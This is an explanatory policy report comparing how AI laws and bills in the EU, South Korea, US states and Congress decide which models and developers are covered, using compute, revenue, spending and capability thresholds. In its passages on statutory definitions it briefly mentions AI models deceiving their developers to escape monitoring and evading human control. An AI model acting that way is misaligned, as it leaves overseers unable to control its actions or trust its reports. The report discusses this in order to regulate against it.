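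The proposal for exact counting is right, and European guidelines have since partly carried it out. The percentile would give regulators a steady supply of current models to examine, which would help new institutes build their skills. But it does badly on timing, because a developer starting a training run could not know how its model would rank against models that others had yet to release. The number of models covered would also depend on how many small ones developers published. If they released 1,000 models in a year instead of 200, the top 5 to 10% would grow from 10 to 20 models to 50 to 100, even if no more of them were dangerous.

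### Tests, users and money

Dangerous-capability tests come closest to measuring what a regulator wants to know. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have a federal body develop a dynamic definition of frontier models based on the capabilities relevant to the risks. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look. Even accurate tests would create this incentive, and whether the tests are reliable enough is a separate question. Failing to look would be especially harmful while the public depends on these companies for most of what it knows about the risks. A compute threshold that requires testing avoids this incentive because developers above the threshold must test regardless of what they expect to find.

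Writers disagree about which measure outsiders can verify more easily. Heim and Koessler favour compute, while Bommasani and colleagues point out that outsiders may be able to reproduce a test, whereas checking compute may require monitoring the developer's chips. The answer depends on the outsider. A cloud provider can count operations but can't easily repeat a test, and the reverse is true of a university with access to the finished model.

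Public documents may reveal little about a model's training compute, as with Mistral Large 4. Gerke reports that the company trained it on 3,800 NVIDIA Grace Blackwell chips, but a chip count alone does not give the total compute. Anyone can download the model's weights, but news.at could not tell from the company's documents how EU rules classify the model.

User numbers are useful for judging a different kind of danger, because an error in a model that 50 million people rely on can do widespread harm even if the model has no exceptional abilities. But they are known only after release, which is too late for any rule on training or internal use, and they don't measure the risk that someone steals a model before then. Developers who publish weights may never know how many people use their models.

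A threshold in money is easy for legislators to understand, but companies pay different prices for the same computation. The run of 10^26 FLOP that costs 70 million dollars at 1.80 dollars per chip-hour would cost about 117 million at three dollars. With a threshold of 100 million, the developer paying the lower price would be exempt. A law could prescribe a standard price, but somebody would have to keep it up to date.

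### The case for looking at the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base the trigger on the company. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than a billion dollars on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They give the amount as an example and don't specify which duties should follow.

They argue in part that some serious risks don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor safety. A highly capable agent with no hazardous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it might also be more dangerous together than apart. A rule about individual models could miss these risks, while a rule about companies can require good security and oversight of internal use.

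A company is also easier to define than a model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models, so a rule that requires disclosure for each "new model" must define how much change makes a model new. A covered company could report at regular intervals on whatever it is training, storing or running. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where a failure in a firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug regulators approve products one at a time. This makes sense because a pill already on the shelf doesn't usually become more dangerous when its maker changes its procedures.

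Counting operations will get harder too. Suppose a company uses a regulated model to discover a much more efficient design, then trains a new model with that design below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the new model should be regulated because a regulated model discovered its design. They accept that such questions can be answered, but states may answer them differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another. Research spending changes more slowly than training methods do, and legislators without technical training can understand it.

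A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Courts and regulators already deal with this in banking, labour and bankruptcy law by treating firms under common control as one. So few companies develop frontier models that an attempt would also be easy to notice.

### The DeepSeek objection

Three weeks before that paper appeared, Bommasani and colleagues had advised against generic developer thresholds. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as proof that a small organisation can build a very influential and potentially risky model. Even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI might look small by headcount. A threshold based on total size could also cover a very large company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

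Counting only spending on AI research deals with the last problem, and it would cover a company with few employees and a very large computing budget. It may not cover DeepSeek, because a developer that achieves similar results for much less money could stay below a billion dollars, and a foreign regulator might struggle to find out what it had spent.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that rules for the largest companies will not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for everyone else. They suggest investing heavily in defending critical infrastructure, and argue that the leading companies would still need rules of their own. That seems right. Developer spending can then be used to decide which companies should have company-wide duties, but it cannot show that everyone else's models are safe.

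### Why legislators combine compute with revenue

Some American state laws now measure both the model and its developer. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have trained a model above a compute threshold and also exceed a revenue threshold. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, combined a compute threshold with training cost rather than developer revenue. Critics had objected that the compute threshold would cover far more than frontier models as computing became cheaper, and legislators added a requirement that the training compute cost at least 100 million dollars.

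The revenue condition excludes universities and start-ups, which a compute threshold alone would eventually cover as computing prices fell. If the law looked only at revenue, it would cover any large bank or retailer that trained a modest model, so the compute condition is needed too. Once a company meets both conditions, the law can also impose duties on the whole company, including its work on smaller models like o1-mini that would never cross a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard mixed triggers as a possible step towards their own approach, though compute remains difficult to count.

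When a law requires both conditions, a developer that fails to meet either one is exempt. A start-up that had raised two billion dollars and spent it on a frontier model could be exempt because it had almost no revenue, even though its model might be as dangerous as any competitor's and the company could easily afford to test it. Research spending would therefore be a better second condition than revenue for identifying developers able to build and test dangerous models, though revenue is better for sparing firms that have little money coming in. A legislator who wants to do both could impose cheap duties, such as notification, on every developer above the compute threshold and add the expensive ones only for those that also exceed a financial threshold.

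## Which laws use thresholds, and what do they require?

By December 2026, the European Union, South Korea and three US states had laws that set safety requirements for AI models above a compute threshold. California, New York and Illinois also use a revenue threshold, so the more expensive requirements apply only to large companies. The US federal government has no comparable statute, but President Trump's June 2026 executive order asks developers to voluntarily show the government new models.

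The European and American state laws can apply to models that already exist, although some of their duties apply only to new releases. In 2023, every released model was below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A handful now exceed it, according to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' briefings.

The table shows when each duty begins. A "large" developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

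| Law or order | Line | Who is covered | Duties during training | Duties for internal use | Duties at release and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can designate other models | Companies that put the model on the EU market | Notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the line or learning that the model will meet it | No separate duty | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
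| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | 10^26 FLOP, plus revenue for the heavier duties | Frontier developers; more for large ones | Large: publish and follow a safety framework | Large: send the state risk summaries, normally every three months | All: publish a transparency report, report incidents. Large: add risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Same | Same | Large: file a disclosure statement, publish and follow a framework | Large: same summaries | Same as California, with faster incident reports |
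| Illinois SB 315 (in stages from 2027) | Same | Same | Large: file a disclosure statement from 2027; framework and annual audit from 2028 | Large: same summaries | Same as New York |
| South Korea AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) | 10^26 FLOP, plus other conditions | AI businesses whose systems meet them | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Covered by the same general duty | Monitor and respond to safety incidents |
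| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, rescinded 2025) | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data | Companies developing or intending to develop such models | Report training plans, security measures and red-team results | None specific | None specific |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No figure; an official decides | Developers who volunteer | None | None | Offer the government early access before release |

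### The European and Korean laws

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to belong to the "systemic risk" category, to which the Act's heavier rules apply. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, so the deadline can pass while the model is still in training.

With its notification, the developer may submit arguments that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. If these don't convince the Commission, the heavier rules apply. The developer therefore has the burden of proof, and the Commission doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous before it can act.

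The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII to the Act lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the compute used for training, which the Commission can also estimate from cost, time or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text or images;
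- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use;
- its reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end users.

This is close to the risk index Hooker proposed, except that the annex gives no weights to its criteria. A model could qualify mainly because many businesses depend on it, even if its abilities were ordinary. Six months after a designation, a developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider it.

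Article 55 requires the provider of a model in the systemic-risk category to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the model and its hardware from attack. How early these duties begin is less clear. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its use, and the Commission's guidelines say a model's life starts with its main pre-training run. But Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A developer that trained a very capable model and never offered it in the EU would generally be outside the Act.

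South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. A presidential decree, rather than the Act itself, sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and adds conditions about how advanced the technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety or rights. A covered business must manage risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry. The added conditions make the rule narrower than a compute threshold alone, but they make it harder for developers to tell whether it covers them.

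### One template in three American states

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. New York's threshold originally combined 10^26 operations with a training cost of more than $100 million, but the state dropped the cost test to match California, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois enacted its law on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one core template.

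All three define a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run. Suppose a company uses 9.5 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, so the model crosses the threshold during post-training, when the company may already be using early versions. Under the amendment text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. If the company in this example had planned both stages in advance, it would therefore be covered from the first day of training.

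Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. If the company is below the revenue threshold, the report only has to give contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. Such a company doesn't have to test the model for dangerous capabilities.

A large developer must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains how the company protects unreleased weights, uses outside assessors, responds to incidents and decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk". New York defines that as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a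 weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The law determines which companies need a framework based on their compute and revenue, but each company sets its own capability thresholds by deciding which test results call for more protection. A careless company could therefore comply with much weaker standards than a cautious one, although either risks a penalty if it breaks the standards it has published.

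New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only against large developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish a transparency report and report incidents, but neither text sets a civil penalty for failing to do so. A well-funded start-up with almost no revenue would therefore have few duties and little risk of punishment for ignoring them. New York also fully exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research.

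The states differ most in how they supervise large developers. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three shorten this to 24 hours when someone's life is in imminent danger. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts, and to pay for their supervision. Operating without a statement can cost $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That is a weak deterrent, since it is less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of even the smallest company that counts as large.

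Only Illinois requires an independent audit every year. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version printed before the governor signed the bill. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must provide unredacted documents, but it can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

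The audit checks whether the company has complied with the law's framework and reporting rules, and how well its internal controls work. It doesn't certify that any model is safe, which is sensible while evaluators can't do that reliably. An auditor can still establish whether a company ran the tests it promised. The public gets a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of the company receiving it.

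### Two federal orders

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025, applied earlier in a model's life than most current laws. It required companies developing or planning to develop a sufficiently large model to tell the government about their training plans, the security of their weights and the results of their red-team tests. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the threshold in SB 315 matches the order's general threshold of 10^26 operations. None of the three states adopted the order's lower threshold for biological models.

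The order also required the owners of very large computing clusters to report them. One condition for reporting was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Running at full speed, a cluster with that capacity would reach 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days. The government could therefore learn that someone had the means to train a covered model before any training began, but it could not use these reporting rules to forbid the training.

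President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contains no compute figure and leaves the director of the National Security Agency to determine which models it covers. It directs federal officials to set up a voluntary process through which developers give the government access to models before wider release, according to a Mondaq briefing on federal AI policy. The order asks some companies to give the government 30 days to review a model before release, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.

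Leaving the choice to an official makes it easier to include a small model with unusual hacking ability. But a developer planning a training run can't tell from the order whether its model will be covered, and outsiders can't easily check whether the official treats similar companies alike.

Federal practice appears to have become stricter since June. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the White House's Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It also described government approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach. If so, developers now need something close to a licence, though no statute requires one, and a later president could drop the requirement as easily as Trump rescinded Biden's order.

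### Which duties begin before release?

Much of the public disclosure that the state laws require happens at release. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it "deploys" a model, which New York defines as making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it doesn't count. A company can therefore train a model, test it with outside experts and use it internally for months without publishing a transparency report.

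Large developers have other duties that begin earlier. From January 2027, both New York and Illinois bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This is the closest any of the three laws comes to a condition on training, but it requires corporate information and a fee, not evidence that the training will be safe. The framework, which is more relevant to safety, must cover the security of unreleased weights and the company's review of risks before it uses a model "extensively" internally.

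Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they agree on another schedule. A quarterly summary could arrive up to three months after a company starts using a dangerous model.

Neither the New York nor the Illinois text defines internal use. Engineers who write software with an unreleased model are clearly using it internally. It is less clear whether an evaluator who has the model attack a practice network is too, or whether the developer must report the risk of that test. Both texts define catastrophic risk broadly enough to include harm from a model's development, but neither specifies how a developer must contain a hazardous test, so each company decides that in its own framework.

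The duty to report incidents also applies before release, but the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. In New York and Illinois, theft of a model's weights or loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts without an injury, but only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An attack like the one on Hugging Face in July 2026 might not be reportable if nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived its developer. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the incidents AI companies recently disclosed caused no widespread deaths and no damage above a billion dollars. State officials who want warning of serious accidents need to hear about incidents well below that level.

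### The bills in Congress

Federal proposals began with the same compute threshold as the states and have since moved towards stronger government powers before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an early example, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal unveiled in autumn 2025. Developers of models above 10^26 operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. They could not deploy a model or publish its weights unless they complied, and the minimum penalty would be one million dollars a day. Because the ban applies to deployment, a developer could still train a model and use it internally, although officials could demand its weights.

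In June 2026, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined the 10^26 threshold with a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, and would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would have required large developers to get an outside audit every six months and disclose their risk assessments before each release.

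The draft's sponsors later split it into separate bills and introduced its safety rules on 23 July as the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The act keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations for frontier models but changes how it identifies large companies. A "large" developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

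Large developers would have to publish a framework, register with the government and undergo an annual compliance audit. Very large developers would also need continuing assessment, covering both internal use and release, by a licensed outside organisation that reports at least every six months. The bill also widens the definition of a reportable incident to include any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control over such a model, even if nobody is hurt.

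The most important power before release is the emergency order. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, internal use or deployment of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only with a new finding. This power would apply to every frontier developer, regardless of revenue.

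Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. The draft builds on the company's June 2026 framework. Baker Botts reports that the framework would cover developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. These developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular outside review. The Department of Commerce could stop a model's release or use only if it persuaded a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

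Anthropic's rule covers a company that meets either its revenue test or its spending test, and this matters as much as the figures. Two invented companies, each of which has trained a model above the compute threshold, show the effect. The first is a start-up that spends two billion dollars a year on AI research and has ten million in annual revenue. It does not count as large under the three state laws. Nor does it under the FRONTIER Act, because its revenue over 36 months would come to 30 million dollars. Anthropic's rule would cover it because of its spending. The second is a carmaker with 100 billion dollars in annual revenue, none of it from AI, that has spent 400 million in total on AI development. It counts as large under the state laws and the June draft, but not under the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's rule.

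If the aim is to cover companies that can afford safety work and are serious about frontier development, Anthropic's rule classifies the start-up better than the other rules do. Its treatment of the carmaker is less convincing, because the carmaker has also trained a frontier model and could easily pay to test it.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have displaced the three state laws on the matters it covered. Trahan reworked the bill during November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than itself. The revision would also add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan had released it by 4 December, but Obernolte had not formally signed on.

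Two stronger proposals appeared in the same week. Hashim and colleagues describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime that requires approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Of the federal proposals described here, it most directly makes testing a condition of internal use. It would also let federal officials limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities.

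Another bill sets its threshold by capability. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the bill's criteria for superintelligence, including the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without authorisation. Some existing models arguably do both to some degree, so which models the bill covers depends heavily on how regulators combine and interpret the criteria.

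None of these proposals is law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Crowell & Moring expect divided government to leave the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the government could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Even if the act became law in January 2027, its main testing rules would start in about July 2028, six months after the Illinois audit requirement.

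## How high should the line be?

Most of the laws and bills described above set the line at either 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and the choice greatly affects how many models are covered. In mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, listed 33 public models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Only two had estimates above 10^26, and the estimate for one of those, Claude Opus 4, was uncertain enough that the true figure might have been below 10^26.

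### Above, at or below the frontier

Heim and Koessler describe three levels at which a legislator could set a compute threshold. The highest is above the compute used to train any existing model. In 2024 that meant 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, and the US executive order then in force took this approach. A threshold this high lets a regulator concentrate on the few models most likely to have abilities nobody has seen before. But nobody has to examine a dangerous model that already exists, or one that a developer builds with less compute than the threshold.

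A threshold at the frontier also covers the best existing models. In 2024, such a threshold would have fallen between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and the EU chose 10^25. Heim and Koessler thought the leading models of the time might already show warning signs of some dangerous capabilities. Several companies had reported that their own models were safe in this respect. A frontier threshold lets a government check those reports and make sure competitors run tests too.

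A threshold below the frontier, at 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP in 2024, gives a margin of safety against abilities that testers have missed. It is also the option most likely to burden developers whose models turn out to be harmless, and the regulator has to check all their reports. Heim and Koessler called it very cautious, but thought it could become the right option if models improved faster than society could adapt.

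These bands are out of date. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, well inside the band that was above the frontier a year earlier.

A threshold is over-inclusive if it covers models that pose little risk and under-inclusive if it leaves out models that pose a lot. Raising it reduces the first error and increases the second. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers a model built by the Saudi oil company Aramco, which Epoch AI estimates took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It probably misses o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI models that reason before they answer. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exclude the Aramco model but still miss the small reasoning models.

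Heim and Koessler suggest a partial remedy for under-inclusion. Regulators should judge each level of compute by what finished products can do, with their tools and post-training. They could then set the threshold about ten times lower than the level that concerns them, to allow for improvements developers have yet to find. For example, if models became concerning at 10^26 FLOP, regulators would set the threshold at 10^25. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 estimates, this would have increased the number of covered models from two to 33.

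### Why stricter duties call for higher thresholds

Heim and Koessler also propose a rule of thumb: all else equal, the stricter the requirement, the higher the threshold should be. A simple calculation shows why. Let c be the cost of complying with a duty for one model, h the size of the harm that the model might do, and p the probability that the duty averts that harm. Covering the model is worthwhile when the expected harm averted is greater than the cost:

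p × h > c, or p > c/h

Suppose p is 0.1% for models below the frontier, 2% for models at the frontier and 20% for models above it. These probabilities are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. The table shows which models the duty should cover as the other two quantities change.

| Harm and cost | Break-even probability | Models worth covering |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is 30 times the cost | 3.3% | Above the frontier only |
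| Harm is 100 times the cost | 1% | At and above the frontier |
| Same harm as in the row above, but the cost doubles | 2% | Above the frontier; models at the frontier exactly break even |
| Harm is 2,000 times the original cost | 0.05% | All three groups |

If the cost doubles, covering models at the frontier only breaks even, and any further increase would make covering them a mistake. This is a simple example of Heim and Koessler's rule, which also applies when costs fall. Suppose an audit costs two million dollars and the possible harm is 200 million, as in the second row. A notification form that costs 10,000 dollars to complete has a break-even probability of only 0.005%. Even if the form were a tenth as likely as the audit to avert the harm, the lowest probability among the three groups would be 0.01%, so the form would be worth requiring for all of them. A legislator imposing both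 requirements should therefore set a separate threshold for each.

The size of the harm matters as much as its probability. The American state laws count property damage above a billion dollars as catastrophic. For harm of that size, the break-even probability for a two-million-dollar audit is 0.2%, so frontier models easily qualify and models below the frontier do not. People who expect much larger catastrophes will want a lower threshold, even if they agree with others about the probabilities.

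The calculation leaves out a lot. The value of p must account for both how dangerous the model is and how well the duty works. If one model in ten could do the harm, and a test followed by a fix would prevent it half the time, p would be at most 5%. An evaluation that usually misses the danger would lower p for every group and might not be worth its cost for any of them.

Nobody knows p with much confidence, either. A regulator might estimate it at 2% for frontier models but think the true figure could be 0.2% or 10%. Examining a few of those models would help narrow the range, a benefit the formula leaves out. That is a reason to start with a threshold somewhat lower than the formula implies and raise it if the models prove harmless.

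The cost c leaves out companies that give up. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that small start-ups unable to undergo even a light audit might not launch their products. Their customers would also lose out, and that loss would not appear in any company's compliance costs. To reduce such errors, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions. These would help harmless start-ups above the threshold but would not address dangerous models below it.

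### How many models would each threshold cover?

The formula also treats each model separately, but a regulator has to examine all the covered models with the same staff. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the number of notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Notable models are those that are widely used, highly cited, expensive to train, historically significant or the best of their kind. It estimated how much the largest training runs would cost and how much computation the money would buy, then assumed that the training compute of other models would be spread out below the largest much as in the past.

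| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

In the median scenario, the total number of models above the threshold roughly doubles every year between 2027 and 2030. About 205 new models would cross it in those three years, an average of 68 a year. The lightest tests at the UK's AI Security Institute take one to two weeks per model, so testing them all would take 68 to 137 weeks of work a year, enough to occupy two or three teams. A regulator could manage that, but thorough audits of 68 models a year would be much harder to staff.

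The projections count training runs, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which the company made by training V3 further, count as one model. A law that treated each variant as a separate model would cover more models. The projections also become less complete at lower thresholds, because small models are less likely to count as notable. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that probably took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, but only 156 of them counted as notable.

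So far, the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP seems to be growing more slowly than in the median scenario, which had about ten by the start of 2026. Mondaq's briefing from later that year mentions only a handful, which is closer to the conservative scenario. But the evidence is weak, because many developers don't publish their training compute. Eight of the 33 models on the mid-2025 list had no numerical estimate. For some models, Epoch AI inferred compute from test scores, using a method that was off by an average factor of 2.2 when tested on models with known figures.

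There is also reason to be cautious about the median projection, which assumes that the number of notable models released each year grows by 18%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that releases fell in 2025 in all the major regions. The fall may not weaken the forecast much, since the United States, China and South Korea still released 85 notable models between them, close to the 88 that Epoch AI extrapolated for the whole world that year, though the two counts may treat variants differently.

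At 10^25 FLOP the numbers were already larger in mid-2025. Epoch AI listed 33 models above the threshold and found 22 more that were probably below it but that it could not rule out. The true number was therefore between about 33 and 55 if the estimates for the listed models were right, and developers have released many models since. An official count should eventually replace these estimates, because the EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*.

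### Thresholds that follow the frontier

A relative threshold can keep the number of covered models from growing without limit. The simplest kind uses rank. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* calls a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. Other definitions compare performance. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by AI companies, uses one for membership. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely used for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. The Forum made the definition broader than the current state of the art so that more companies could contribute to its work.

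Brundage and colleagues similarly define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose benchmark scores are no more than a year behind the best.

The common objection that a developer cannot know in advance where it will stand under such definitions is only partly true. The Forum's definition compares a new model with models that have been in wide use for a year, so the comparison models for any release in the next 12 months are already on the market. A developer planning a release in that period can look up the scores its model would have to beat to count as frontier. It can't look up its own model's score, because it hasn't finished training the model. For a later release, it knows neither. A fixed compute threshold avoids both problems.

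A model may beat all its older competitors at programming but lose to several of them at biology, and the Forum's definition doesn't specify on how many benchmarks it must beat them. This ambiguity is tolerable when the definition determines who may join an association. If it determined who had to pay for an audit, companies would have a strong incentive to choose the benchmarks that suited them.

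Relative thresholds also move for reasons unrelated to danger. Brundage and colleagues point out that if progress slowed, very few systems would be covered. The best score from a year ago would be almost as high as today's, so only the leaders would reach it. A model just behind them would avoid the requirements without having become any safer. When progress is fast, last year's best score is comparatively low, so many more systems reach it.

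Heim and Koessler mention a dynamic compute threshold, set at a tenth of the compute of the largest model at any given time. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that it could move abruptly. Before Grok-3, the largest model with a numerical estimate was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25 on the day of its release. The rules would then have stopped covering GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, each at about 3.8 × 10^25, because another company had trained a larger model.

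A relative definition is therefore better suited to choosing which models a government institute should test next, where a mistake does little harm and the institute can correct it the following month. Brundage and colleagues wanted any legal threshold to be easy to change, and did not propose their definition as final legal wording. They also suggested that separate thresholds for particular dangers could catch specialised systems with poor general scores.

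### The case for a cap far below current models

Some people think all these thresholds are much too high. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, wants governments to stop large training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need no permission. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps these figures and adds a ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP.

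The idea of a global limit predates MIRI's proposal. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a moratorium on dangerous AI development, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) collected technical and legal methods of enforcing a limit. MIRI's figures are unusually low. By Epoch AI's estimates, training GPT-4 took 21 times as much compute as the cap would allow, and training Grok-3 took 460 times as much. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the cap and gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with published weights, took about five times.

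MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run at the cap would cost about $1 million, which is close to the roughly $700,000 it would cost at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. With approval, a developer could train a model with eight billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula C ≈ 6ND. Without approval, it could train a model with one billion parameters on 1.6 trillion tokens. People could keep using any model that existed before the agreement, regardless of size.

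MIRI agrees with defenders of the exemption that today's frontier models "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense", by which it means able to take power from humanity permanently. The defenders conclude that strict rules can wait for the next models, whereas MIRI concludes that governments should halt development now, before anyone has trained a dangerous model.

Scher and colleagues argue for a low cap because nobody can predict how much training would produce a catastrophically dangerous model. If the cap is too low, people lose some useful technology until governments raise it, but if it is too high, there may be no chance to correct the mistake. Waiting for clear evidence also makes control harder. Before a dangerous model exists, governments need to watch only the large chip clusters that could train it. Afterwards they must also control everyone who could run a copy, which would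 require much more intrusive monitoring.

The low figure also accounts for progress in algorithms, which will let a training run of 10^24 FLOP produce a more capable model by the time any treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on better algorithms too, because a limit on compute alone would not stop models from improving. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research.

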